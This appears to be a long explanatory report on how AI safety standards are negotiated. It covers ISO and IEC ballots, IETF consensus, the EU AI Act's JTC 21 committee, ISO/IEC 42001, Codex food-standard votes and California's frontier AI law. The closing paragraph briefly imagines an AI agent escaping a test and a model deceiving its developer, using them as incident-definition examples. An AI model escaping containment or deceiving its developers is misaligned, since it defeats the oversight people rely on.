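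A committee's participating members, the countries that have committed to taking an active part in it, vote on the proposal. Under a long-standing rule, two-thirds of those voting must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts for the work. A working group of these experts then writes a draft. National bodies nominate the experts, who speak for themselves rather than for their countries.

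National bodies comment on the draft once it reaches the full committee. On a form, they list the clause, their comment and the change they want, and the committee records beside each entry how it responded. A country that wants "serious incident" to include near misses has to suggest wording, which others can then accept without sharing the concern behind it. The committee may circulate several drafts this way.

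When the leaders judge that the committee has consensus, the draft goes to an enquiry, in which every national body in ISO or IEC may vote, even those that took no part in the committee. A final yes-or-no vote follows, though the committee can skip it if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. A national body that thinks a committee has broken the rules can appeal, first to the parent committee and then to the management board.

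The 2026 edition puts this process under more time pressure. Rossi (2026) told ISO's members in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* that every project must now reach approval within 36 months. An international standard can get one extension of up to a year, and ISO will automatically cancel a project that runs out of time. Committees can also shorten the vote on a new proposal from twelve weeks to eight.

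A deadline of this kind gives members who want a standard a reason to drop whatever they still disagree on, while members who would rather have no standard can gain by prolonging the discussion. In a text on AI safety, the most specific material is likely to be dropped, because a disputed limit delays a draft more than a general duty does.

Outside organisations that ISO and IEC recognise can take a shorter route by submitting an existing text for adoption. This could become important if AI companies go ahead with their plan for their own standards body.

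### Counting the votes

A draft must pass the same two tests at the enquiry and at the final vote. At least two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, according to a briefing on the current rules by the Japanese Standards Association, or JSA. The table applies both tests to four invented ballots.

| Ballot | Participating members (yes–no) | Other national bodies (yes–no) | Participating members in favour | All votes that are negative | Result |
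|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21–7 | 0–0 | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| B | 20–8 | 0–0 | 71.4% | 28.6% | Fails |
| C | 20–6 | 0–0 | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| D | 10–6 | 14–0 | 62.5% | 20% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes decides the result. A draft needs at least three votes in favour for every vote against, so a 20 to 8 vote fails even though 71% of the voters support the draft, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters in ballot D, where 24 of 30 countries vote for the standard but too many of the participating members vote against it. It stops countries that had little to do with a draft from approving it over the objections of the members that worked on it.

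When two committees write a standard together, only the participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds, according to the JSA briefing. If ISO's AI committee and its information security committee wrote a standard on stolen model weights together, the choice of lead committee would determine whose members had this extra protection. Krasner's point that power includes deciding who takes part applies here too, on a small scale.

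An earlier edition of ISO's rules excludes abstentions from the count in every vote. Ballot C is the same as ballot B except that two of the eight opponents abstain, and the draft now passes with no new supporters. A chair who is two votes short can therefore look for opponents who are willing to abstain, which is usually easier than persuading them to vote in favor.

Earlier editions also excluded negative votes that came without technical reasons. If two of the eight opponents in ballot B had written only "no", the result would again have been 20 to 6. Under that rule, only a "no" vote needs a reason to be counted. One country can vote yes to protect job applicants, another to help its exporters, and a third because its experts have promised to support a colleague's project, and none of them has to state its reason.

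Even the reasons that opponents write down may not be their real ones. A security ministry might dislike a reporting standard because it expects foreign rivals to learn too much from the reports. Because that reason is political, its national body would look for a technical fault, such as an unclear definition. If the working group fixes the definition, the ministry has to find another fault or drop its objection. Requiring technical objections makes opposition easier to deal with, but it also makes the committee's records a poor guide to what countries wanted.

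The same earlier rules prohibited formal discussion of national positions while a ballot was open. Countries could still phone each other, but the committee could not officially show them how a vote was going.

### Answering objections, or weighing countries

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has no national members and avoids voting. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list. A chair may gauge opinion at a meeting by asking people to hum for or against a proposal. The chair then decides whether the group has what the IETF calls rough consensus.

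Pete Resnick explained how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) judges rough consensus in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), an informational document also known as RFC 7282. He says the chair must find out whether the group has dealt with every objection, which means that the group has understood it and has a good answer, even if the person who raised it is not satisfied. A group may therefore lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, if the five have found a flaw that nobody can explain away. It might also have rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against. In Resnick's example, a small group of experts has already answered an objection when a hundred newcomers turn up to support it without adding an argument.

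Suppose a hundred people support the invented 72-hour rule on AI incidents and five point out that nobody can tell when the 72 hours begin. The rule would easily pass an ISO ballot with votes in the same proportions. An IETF chair would have to hold the text back until somebody answered the objection, for instance by specifying that the 72 hours begin when a named officer receives a written report.

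Rough consensus gives more weight to a good argument, but it relies on a chair people trust to recognise one. It also suits questions that have a demonstrable answer. Engineers who disagree about a protocol can often build it and see whether it works. They cannot test whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of unfair rejection is acceptable, so a chair who ruled that the group had answered an objection to that risk would be choosing between values.

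CEN and CENELEC start with drafts and comments, like ISO, but their national members finish with a weighted vote. Under recent editions of their rules, a European standard needs the support of 55% of the members that vote, and the countries of those in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions again do not count. If thirty members vote yes and three vote no, but the three represent 40% of the population, the draft fails because its supporters represent only 60%. The same vote would pass comfortably under ISO's rule. The weighting matters all the more because members must adopt an approved European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones.

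The IETF's procedure protects anyone with a good objection, ISO's protects a minority larger than a quarter, and the European one gives extra protection to populous countries. None of the three requires a standard's supporters to agree on its purpose.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a process without a limit

The best-known AI standard produced through ISO's procedure is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 wrote and ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work. An organisation that follows it can ask an independent auditor for a certificate.

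The standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation must then identify and assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Internal audits and management reviews check whether the organisation is doing this, and it must correct any problems they find.

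Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and its own managers approve the risks that remain after treatment. Suppose two recruitment firms use the same model to rank job applicants. One firm's managers decide that the model may wrongly reject people over fifty up to 2% more often than younger applicants, and the other's choose 15%. Both firms could get a certificate if they have documented their criteria, assessed the effects on applicants and carried out their reviews, because the standard sets no limit of its own. Discrimination law might still stop the second firm.

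This is also why people with different purposes can support the standard. A government that fears catastrophe can expect developers to use the process to look for dangerous capabilities, and a rights regulator can expect them to look for unfair decisions. A company that wants to avoid stricter law gets a certificate to show to legislators. The standard leaves the limit open, so each can imagine its own. If it set a maximum error rate of 5%, a developer whose model is wrong 8% of the time would fail to meet it and have good reason to object.

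Experience with other standards also helped. ISO and IEC have a common structure for management system standards, which the Directives now cover in an annex, and companies had long used it for quality and information security. The structure served as a focal point for the drafters of ISO/IEC 42001, who did not have to negotiate an outline, and many firms could add AI to routines they already had.

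Committees agree on numerical limits when they have accepted ways of measuring and a long record of accidents, as they do for many electrical products. When interests clash, they can divide badly over a limit. In 1995, for example, governments split almost evenly when the international food standards commission voted on limits for growth hormones in beef. Frontier AI currently has both problems, since the measurements are unsettled and a strict limit would hurt some developers much more than others.

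The weakness of a process rule is that a careful organisation and a cynical one can both follow it. A certificate gives a customer some assurance that the firm has looked for risks and made somebody responsible for them. The customer would have to read the firm's own criteria to find out what risks it was prepared to accept.

### Why Europe could not simply adopt it

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and JTC 21, the European committee, needed a standard for it. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, and ruled it unsuitable. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their approach to risk and in the aims of their management systems.

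ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and can include effects on the organisation. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a firm could lose a large contract because its hiring model is too cautious, that is a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, while the risk under the Act is that the model will wrong an applicant. A manager could follow every step in ISO/IEC 42001 and make the model less cautious, which is the opposite of what the Act is for.

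ISO/IEC 42001 left its purpose for users to decide, which helped countries agree on it but became an obstacle once an authority wanted to use the text for one particular purpose. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purpose*. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it was the first harmonised standard the Commission cited for the AI Act.

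The first standard to arrive was about process, which fits the idea that process rules are easier to agree on. But this is only one case, and the drafters of a quality management standard had many older examples to draw on, so they may have had less to invent.

China and the EU, which are further apart politically, may have agreed on another process standard. In Bulgaria, 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* reported that China's market regulator announced at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership. The standard sets out a framework of processes for data quality. The regulator also claimed that it would be an important technical basis for judging conformity with European requirements. But the Chinese government wants credit for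 the standard, and the EU can adopt a text as a European standard without accepting it as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

The Commission would like most harmonised standards to be more concrete than this. It reviews drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. These criteria suit officials who have to decide whether a system complies, but they push drafters towards the kind of requirement that committees find hardest to agree on.

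### The work of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission first asked for standards to support its AI law. The current request, from 2025, covers quality management, conformity assessment and the requirements for high-risk systems, including data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Company engineers and consultants sit in the committee's working groups with academics, officials and campaigners. EU law also provides for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all four have people following the work. Their influence varies. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the main topics. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental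 organisation mostly observes. Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. None of these organisations can vote when the national members approve a standard.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act works in practice. They explain the law to the experts and warn them when a draft departs from it, but they cannot vote and do not write the standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard under EU rules, but it considers the technical content the standards bodies' responsibility as long as the text meets the legal requirements.

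In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. Much of the argument about purpose happens over these seemingly editorial matters. A developer may prefer a general duty to test for bias so that it can choose its own methods, while a consumer group may want a named test with a result that outsiders can check. If one standard deals with risks to fundamental rights and another with accuracy, the experts have to decide which covers a model that is accurate on average but poor at reading women's CVs.

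The choice between existing international texts and new European ones mattered for similar reasons. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would save money if JTC 21 reused it. People who cared mainly about fundamental rights had less to gain from getting a text early if it defined risk wrongly.

The committee fell well behind schedule. By February 2026 the Commission had voiced concern and urged CEN and CENELEC to address the difficulties inside JTC 21. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027, and the EU has since postponed the duties they were meant to support. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but in February it had no plans to do so and preferred to consider guidance to fill the gaps.

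CEN and CENELEC had already taken exceptional measures in October 2025. They allowed a standard to be published after a favourable enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote. They also assigned small groups of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts before these went back to the working groups.

Both measures save time by giving people fewer chances to object. Ten people in a small group can agree on a paragraph in an afternoon, and a hundred others will then find it harder to reopen. A consumer organisation with only one expert to spare may not get a place in the group. The enquiry still lets everyone comment, but a country that is unhappy with how the committee answered its comments no longer gets a second chance to vote no.

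The Commission now wants standards developed faster in every field. Its proposal of October 2026 would cut the average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. These aims conflict somewhat, because an organisation with few staff needs time to read drafts and consult its members. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

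### Who takes part

Large companies have an advantage in any committee that works by discussion because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years, which makes sustained opposition much easier. The Commission acknowledges that the organisations representing consumers, workers and others struggle with the length and cost of the process. It gives them grants, on average about €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but these have to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

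In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify. It later complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission relied on a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched two months after the report. According to that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

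The two majorities may be compatible. A self-employed consultant who advises AI companies might appear as a consultancy in the first count and as an independent in the second. Membership may also have changed, and the people who answer a questionnaire about diversity may not be typical. The complainant had asked for a rule that consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent, which would help clarify the counts.

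Even with better data, counting participants would not show who has the most influence, because one engineer who drafts the text that everyone else comments on can have more than twenty people who attend occasionally. Small Business Standards leads an important working group, which suggests that large companies do not control everything. But as convenor, it is supposed to help the group agree and cannot simply write in what small firms would like.

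The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know how AI systems work, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points are reasonable, and a standard written without developers would probably contain tests that nobody could run. These points justify giving companies a large part in the work, but they are less convincing as reasons for not telling the public which companies are involved.

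### What the public can see

Confidentiality requirements cover all of JTC 21's unfinished projects, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. When experts use information from outside the official minutes, their code of conduct commits them to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

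In September 2025 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the development of AI standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). Her office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so she examined the Commission's supervision of them.

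The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail, but argued that the public's right to see standards begins only when the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes, because they have no legal effect. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the finished standards.

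The Commission rejected the complainant's suggestion of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would keep AI providers out of JTC 21 and deprive it of their knowledge. This is a good argument against that one rule, but it doesn't apply to a list of members and their employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only answer about the list was that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

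In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the enquiry, in which all interested parties can comment on a draft through the national members. They added that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about others, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. People can learn from these what the committee is working on, but they would need the comments and the minutes to find out why it dropped a test for bias and who objected to it.

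Keeping some of this private can help a committee agree. An expert can more easily admit that a rival's proposal is better if the admission won't be published under a company's name. Confidential talks also help people settle on a text without declaring their reasons. But privacy prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee answered an objection or merely outlasted the person who made it. Transparency is also listed first among the World Trade Organization principles that ISO and IEC aim to protect through their Directives.

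Anjinho was not satisfied on this point. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors JTC 21 and what it had done to include more people. She noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

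On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies develop AI standards more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply, but it has at least one practical way to act on her request. Its request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission could propose similar conditions on members' affiliations, or on the publication of minutes, the next time it asks them for a standard.

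## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Committee members can finish a standard without agreeing on its purpose, partly because companies remain free to ignore it. Companies have less freedom once a law attaches consequences to the standard. In the EU, legislators write a duty in general terms and leave the technical detail to the standards bodies. Companies that follow the resulting standard are then presumed to have met the duty. They may still choose another method, so the standard remains formally voluntary. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and machinery this way for decades, and the AI Act extends the method to software that ranks job applicants.

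### From a general duty to the Official Journal

By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had completed this route. It is based on Article 17 of the Act, which lists the subjects that a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market) must cover in its quality management system. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 sent its draft on quality management to national members for comment in October 2025, and their final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, still listed it as "Not Harmonized" then, so a provider would have gained no legal advantage by following it that summer.

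Once the European Commission has checked the finished standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, Article 40 of the AI Act applies. Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission restates this rule, known as the presumption of conformity, in its request to the standards bodies.

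An authority can still argue that the system breaks the law, but it now has to prove it. Suppose a company sells software that marks school exams, and an inspector suspects that it marks dyslexic pupils unfairly. If the company followed a cited standard on accuracy, the inspector needs evidence that the system still falls short of the Act. Otherwise, the company has to persuade the inspector that its own method was good enough. For some biometric systems, a provider that fully applies the harmonised standards may assess its own system, while one that doesn't must bring in an outside assessor.

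The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following the quality management standard creates no presumption about accuracy or bias. The presumption also doesn't yet help developers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament's research service notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, and that the code of practice it recommends instead cannot confer the presumption.

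Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for, or produce standards that deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do this only if no suitable harmonised standard is expected. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but are harder to ignore, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission can therefore overrule a committee on fundamental rights, but it would then have to answer the committee's hardest questions itself.

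### "Judged to be acceptable"

One of those questions is how much risk is too much. Under Article 9 of the Act, a provider must identify the risks that its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and then eliminate or reduce them as far as technically feasible. Some risk will usually remain, and the article requires that this residual risk, for each hazard and for the whole system, "is judged to be acceptable".

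The clause doesn't specify who judges the risk or what level is acceptable. A single level would have been very hard to set, because the European Commission's list of high-risk uses includes exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no one error rate would suit them all. But legislators could have given some guidance on how to weigh a harm to one person against a benefit to another. The European Parliament had wanted a test of reasonableness, but the final article leaves it out. A duty to reduce risk as far as feasible doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can nearly always run one more test, and somebody has to decide when the next one isn't worth its cost.

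Parliament and the member states could agree on the word "acceptable" because it let them postpone deciding what was acceptable. A member who wanted to allow almost no discrimination in hiring could vote for it, and so could one who worried that strict limits would drive small companies out of the market. In Sunstein's terms, they agreed on an abstraction, and the request for a standard left engineers to work out what it meant.

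JTC 21's draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members in May. It requires the provider to have a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk, to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and to keep records of all this. The provider must then test the system and apply risk controls in a fixed order of preference. The draft requires the criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so companies must set those levels themselves, a decision legislators had left to the engineers writing the standard.

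The committee modelled this solution on ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. That standard contains almost the same sentence, with "manufacturers" where the AI draft has "providers". It was an obvious model, since the AI Act follows the EU's product-safety laws and many experts already knew the medical standard. But a patient who accepts the risk of a faulty pacemaker also gets the benefit of a working one. Hiring software saves the employer time, while its mistakes harm rejected applicants, so it is harder to justify letting the seller decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

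The draft does limit the provider's freedom somewhat. Providers have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an annex covers how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. But the annex is informative, which in a standard means it is guidance and not a requirement. The draft also describes the state of the art as what people currently accept as good practice in technology. If most sellers of exam software tolerate one false accusation of cheating per 200 pupils, a new seller can cite their practice to defend the same rate. Sunstein's sentencing commission ran a similar risk of treating existing practice as the benchmark.

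Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed the Commission's original proposal in 2021. They argued that the real rule-making would probably happen in standardisation, and that the standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* examines how to keep the Act's controls proportionate. It treats harmonised standards as one of several tools and calls for further guidance and delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. Officials who used guidance or delegated acts would at least have to give public reasons for their choices.

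The draft's decision not to set an acceptable level of unfairness is defensible, because engineers have no mandate to decide how much society should tolerate. A documented criterion also gives an inspector something to challenge. The wording may still change, since the German standards body, DIN, invited public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Late standards and a later law

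The standards were supposed to help companies comply with the Act, but their absence delayed it. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, then missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated its request in June. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the rules. Mondaq (2026) gives operational reasons: the full set of standards was not expected before late 2026, and several member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessors who would enforce the rules. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Pala, 2026).

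| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legally, the duties could have applied without the standards, because Article 9 does not mention standards. In practice, companies would have had to guess what "acceptable" meant, and new authorities would have had to check their guesses. The timetable of a private committee, JTC 21, therefore determined when the law would take effect. The delay helped companies that wanted more time, though nobody has shown that any member of the committee prolonged the work for this purpose.

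The amendment also postpones a disagreement. Germany and other member states wanted the product laws alone to govern AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar goods, and the previous negotiating session, on 28 April, ended without a deal because of this dispute. In May the negotiators reached a deal by agreeing to the change only for machinery. For the other products, they told the Commission to work out by August 2027 how the AI Act and the product laws should fit together.

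### Food standards before and after 1995

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody knows how the argument over "acceptable" will go once money depends on it. Food standards have a longer record. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies, sets international limits for substances such as pesticides and veterinary drugs in food. For about thirty years these limits were recommendations, and each country decided which to accept. *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2012) compares the early commission to a club of senior food-safety officials who aimed for consensus.

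The World Trade Organization began in January 1995 with an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Members must base their health measures on international standards where these exist. If a measure conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that it is lawful. A country that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification. The AI Act's presumption is similar, but it protects companies that follow a standard rather than governments.

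In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission met in Rome and held what it called a "lengthy and exhaustive debate" on four statements of principle. Members overwhelmingly agreed that standards should rest on sound science, but they disagreed about which other factors could count. The draft allowed factors relevant to protecting consumers' health and to fair trade, and the European countries wanted to broaden this to factors relevant to consumers generally.

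The Europeans also wanted to delete the fourth statement, which offered a way to agree without a shared reason. If countries agreed on the level of health protection but differed over other considerations, those that objected could decline to accept the standard without blocking it. Declining had kept a country free of the standard while each country chose its own. Under the new trade rules, an exporter could rely on a Codex limit against a country that had never accepted it, which probably helps explain why the Europeans objected. The commission adopted all four statements as drafted, with the European Community opposed.

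### Thirty-three votes to twenty-nine

At the same meeting, members then considered limits for five hormones that farmers in some countries use to make cattle grow faster. The European Community banned the practice and imports of meat from the treated cattle. Spain, speaking for the EU countries, asked the commission to wait for a scientific conference planned for later that year. Its motion failed, and the United States asked for a secret ballot on the limits themselves. Members next considered bovine somatotropin, a drug that increases milk production. In 2012 they voted on ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean.

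| Year | Question | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the debate on beef hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 | Failed |
| 1995 | Adopt the limits for beef hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | Passed |
| 1995 | Postpone the debate on bovine somatotropin | 33 | 31 | 6 | Passed |
| 2012 | Adopt the limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | Passed |

Both sets of limits passed because a simple majority was enough. Neither would have passed an ISO ballot, where no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. In 1995, 47% of the votes were negative, and in 2012, 49% were. In both votes, the number of abstentions exceeded the margin of victory.

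After the European Community lost the hormone vote, its observer said that the secret ballot contradicted the commission's promise of transparency and cast doubt on the value of its standards. He suggested that the Community might rethink its participation. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain dissociated themselves from that threat, and Britain dissociated itself from the whole statement.

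The commission postponed its decision on limits for bovine somatotropin, by contrast, in 1995. The delay was supposed to last until the next session, but 17 years later the commission still had not adopted the limits. Opponents raised animal welfare and antibiotic resistance, and supporters replied that these lay outside the commission's remit. In 2015, after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) called a "mammoth debate", the commission again failed to adopt them. Insisting on consensus can spare a body a narrow vote, but may also leave it without a standard for twenty years.

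### The hormones case at the WTO

In October 1995 a British minister, Angela Browning, told Parliament that Codex limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). This was true of the limits themselves. In April 1996 the United States asked the WTO for a panel on the European ban, and Canada did the same in September.

The panel came close to making the limits binding. It reasoned that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection. Europe's ban allowed no residues from hormones used to promote growth, while Codex allowed some, so by this reasoning the ban was not based on the Codex standards. All WTO members would have had to follow limits that Codex had adopted by a margin of four votes, unless they could justify departing from them.

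In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the panel's reading of "based on" as "conform to". The agreement uses both phrases, and the Appellate Body assumed that the negotiators had chosen them deliberately. A measure can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The judges also objected that the panel's reading would turn recommendations into obligations. Europe still lost because its risk assessments did not adequately support the ban. A government could be stricter than Codex, but it had to defend the choice with evidence about health, and consumers' dislike of hormones in beef was not enough.

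Europe kept its hormone ban and accepted extra duties on its goods. From July 1999 the United States could impose up to US$116.8 million a year and Canada up to CN$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive, which it said was scientifically sound, and asked both countries to drop their sanctions, but they refused. In 2008 the Appellate Body let both the ban and the sanctions stand, as the subtitle of the American Society of International Law's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* indicates.

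The parties then negotiated agreements that didn't require them to settle whether hormone-treated beef was safe, or whether safety was the only thing that mattered. In 2009 the EU opened its market further to American beef raised without growth promoters, and the United States suspended its tariffs on certain European products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The U.S.-EU dispute resumed in December 2016. Canada settled in 2017 as part of a wider trade agreement that lets it export 50,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef to the EU duty-free, according to EuroMeatNews' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute after 21 years*.

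### Ractopamine, and what legal force changed

The commission tried harder to find consensus on ractopamine. After it failed to reach one in 2010, its chairperson brought together eleven members, including the EU, the United States, China and Brazil, to look for a solution, according to the commission's 2011 report, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). They did not find one. In 2012 members voted 68 to 64 to decide the matter by a vote, and then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) and WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) both report the final result. The limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram.

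The American delegates thought the opposition rested mainly on consumers' concerns, since the scientists had finished nearly all their work. But the Council of the European Union's draft statement, *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), cited persistent scientific uncertainty as well as ethical concerns about animals, and said Codex should consider "all relevant factors, scientific and non-scientific ones". The parties therefore disagreed about both the evidence and whether evidence about health should decide the matter.

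Governments were less consistent about procedure, and they appear to have valued consensus most when they expected to lose. The United States requested the secret ballot in 1995, and the EU requested the one in 2012. At another session, the commission adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, and the United States complained that members had not had time to consider the legal effect under WTO rules, according to a separate Codex Alimentarius Commission report. In 2012, the United States welcomed the ractopamine result while insisting that voting should be a rare exception.

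Burkard attributes the move towards majority voting to the link with the WTO, and fears that it will undermine the commission's legitimacy. The link can't explain everything, because Europe had already banned the beef hormones when Codex members voted to reject limits for them in 1991, several years before the WTO existed. Trade negotiators were, however, discussing a role for Codex by then.

Countries still agreed on many standards after standards gained legal force. At the session that split over ractopamine, members adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 provisions on food additives, and the American report mentions no vote on them. These had the same status under WTO law as the ractopamine limits. Most countries seem to have wanted the adopted texts to keep harmful residues out of food without obstructing trade. The votes came when countries also cared about how farmers treat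 animals or what consumers want to eat. Trade law made abstaining riskier and winning more valuable, but it didn't create those differences in concerns.

The dispute also extended to whether to evaluate a substance at all. When officials proposed in 2012 that scientists should evaluate zilpaterol, another growth promoter, the EU and others objected that the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus on any limit. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before the science was complete. The commission put zilpaterol on the list for evaluation. AI committees could have a similar argument over whether to develop a test for bias if members expect a regulator to turn the test's results into a limit.

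### How American states use outside standards

American states give voluntary standards legal force differently. California's frontier AI act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not name any standard or presume that a company following one complies with the law. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it uses part of ISO/IEC 42001 and why it leaves out the rest.

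The same section gives the framework legal force by requiring the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The state can therefore hold a company to its own promises, including any promise to follow an outside standard. This gives developers a reason to take their frameworks seriously, but also to promise less in them.

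California did specify the purpose of its law, which is to address catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk in terms of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict and is also meant to address catastrophic risk. A federal reporting rule with the same deadline but written to protect trade secrets might not qualify.

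The AI Act and California's law define incidents differently. Under the AI Act, whose definition the draft European standard copies, a "serious incident" includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Hiring software that unlawfully marked down everyone over fifty would qualify. It would not be a "critical safety incident" in California, a category that includes a loss of control that injures somebody. A stolen model counts in California only if the theft leads to death or injury. An AI agent that escaped from a test and did no damage would probably fall outside the European definition. It would count in California only in narrow circumstances, such as when the model had deceived its developer outside a test in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

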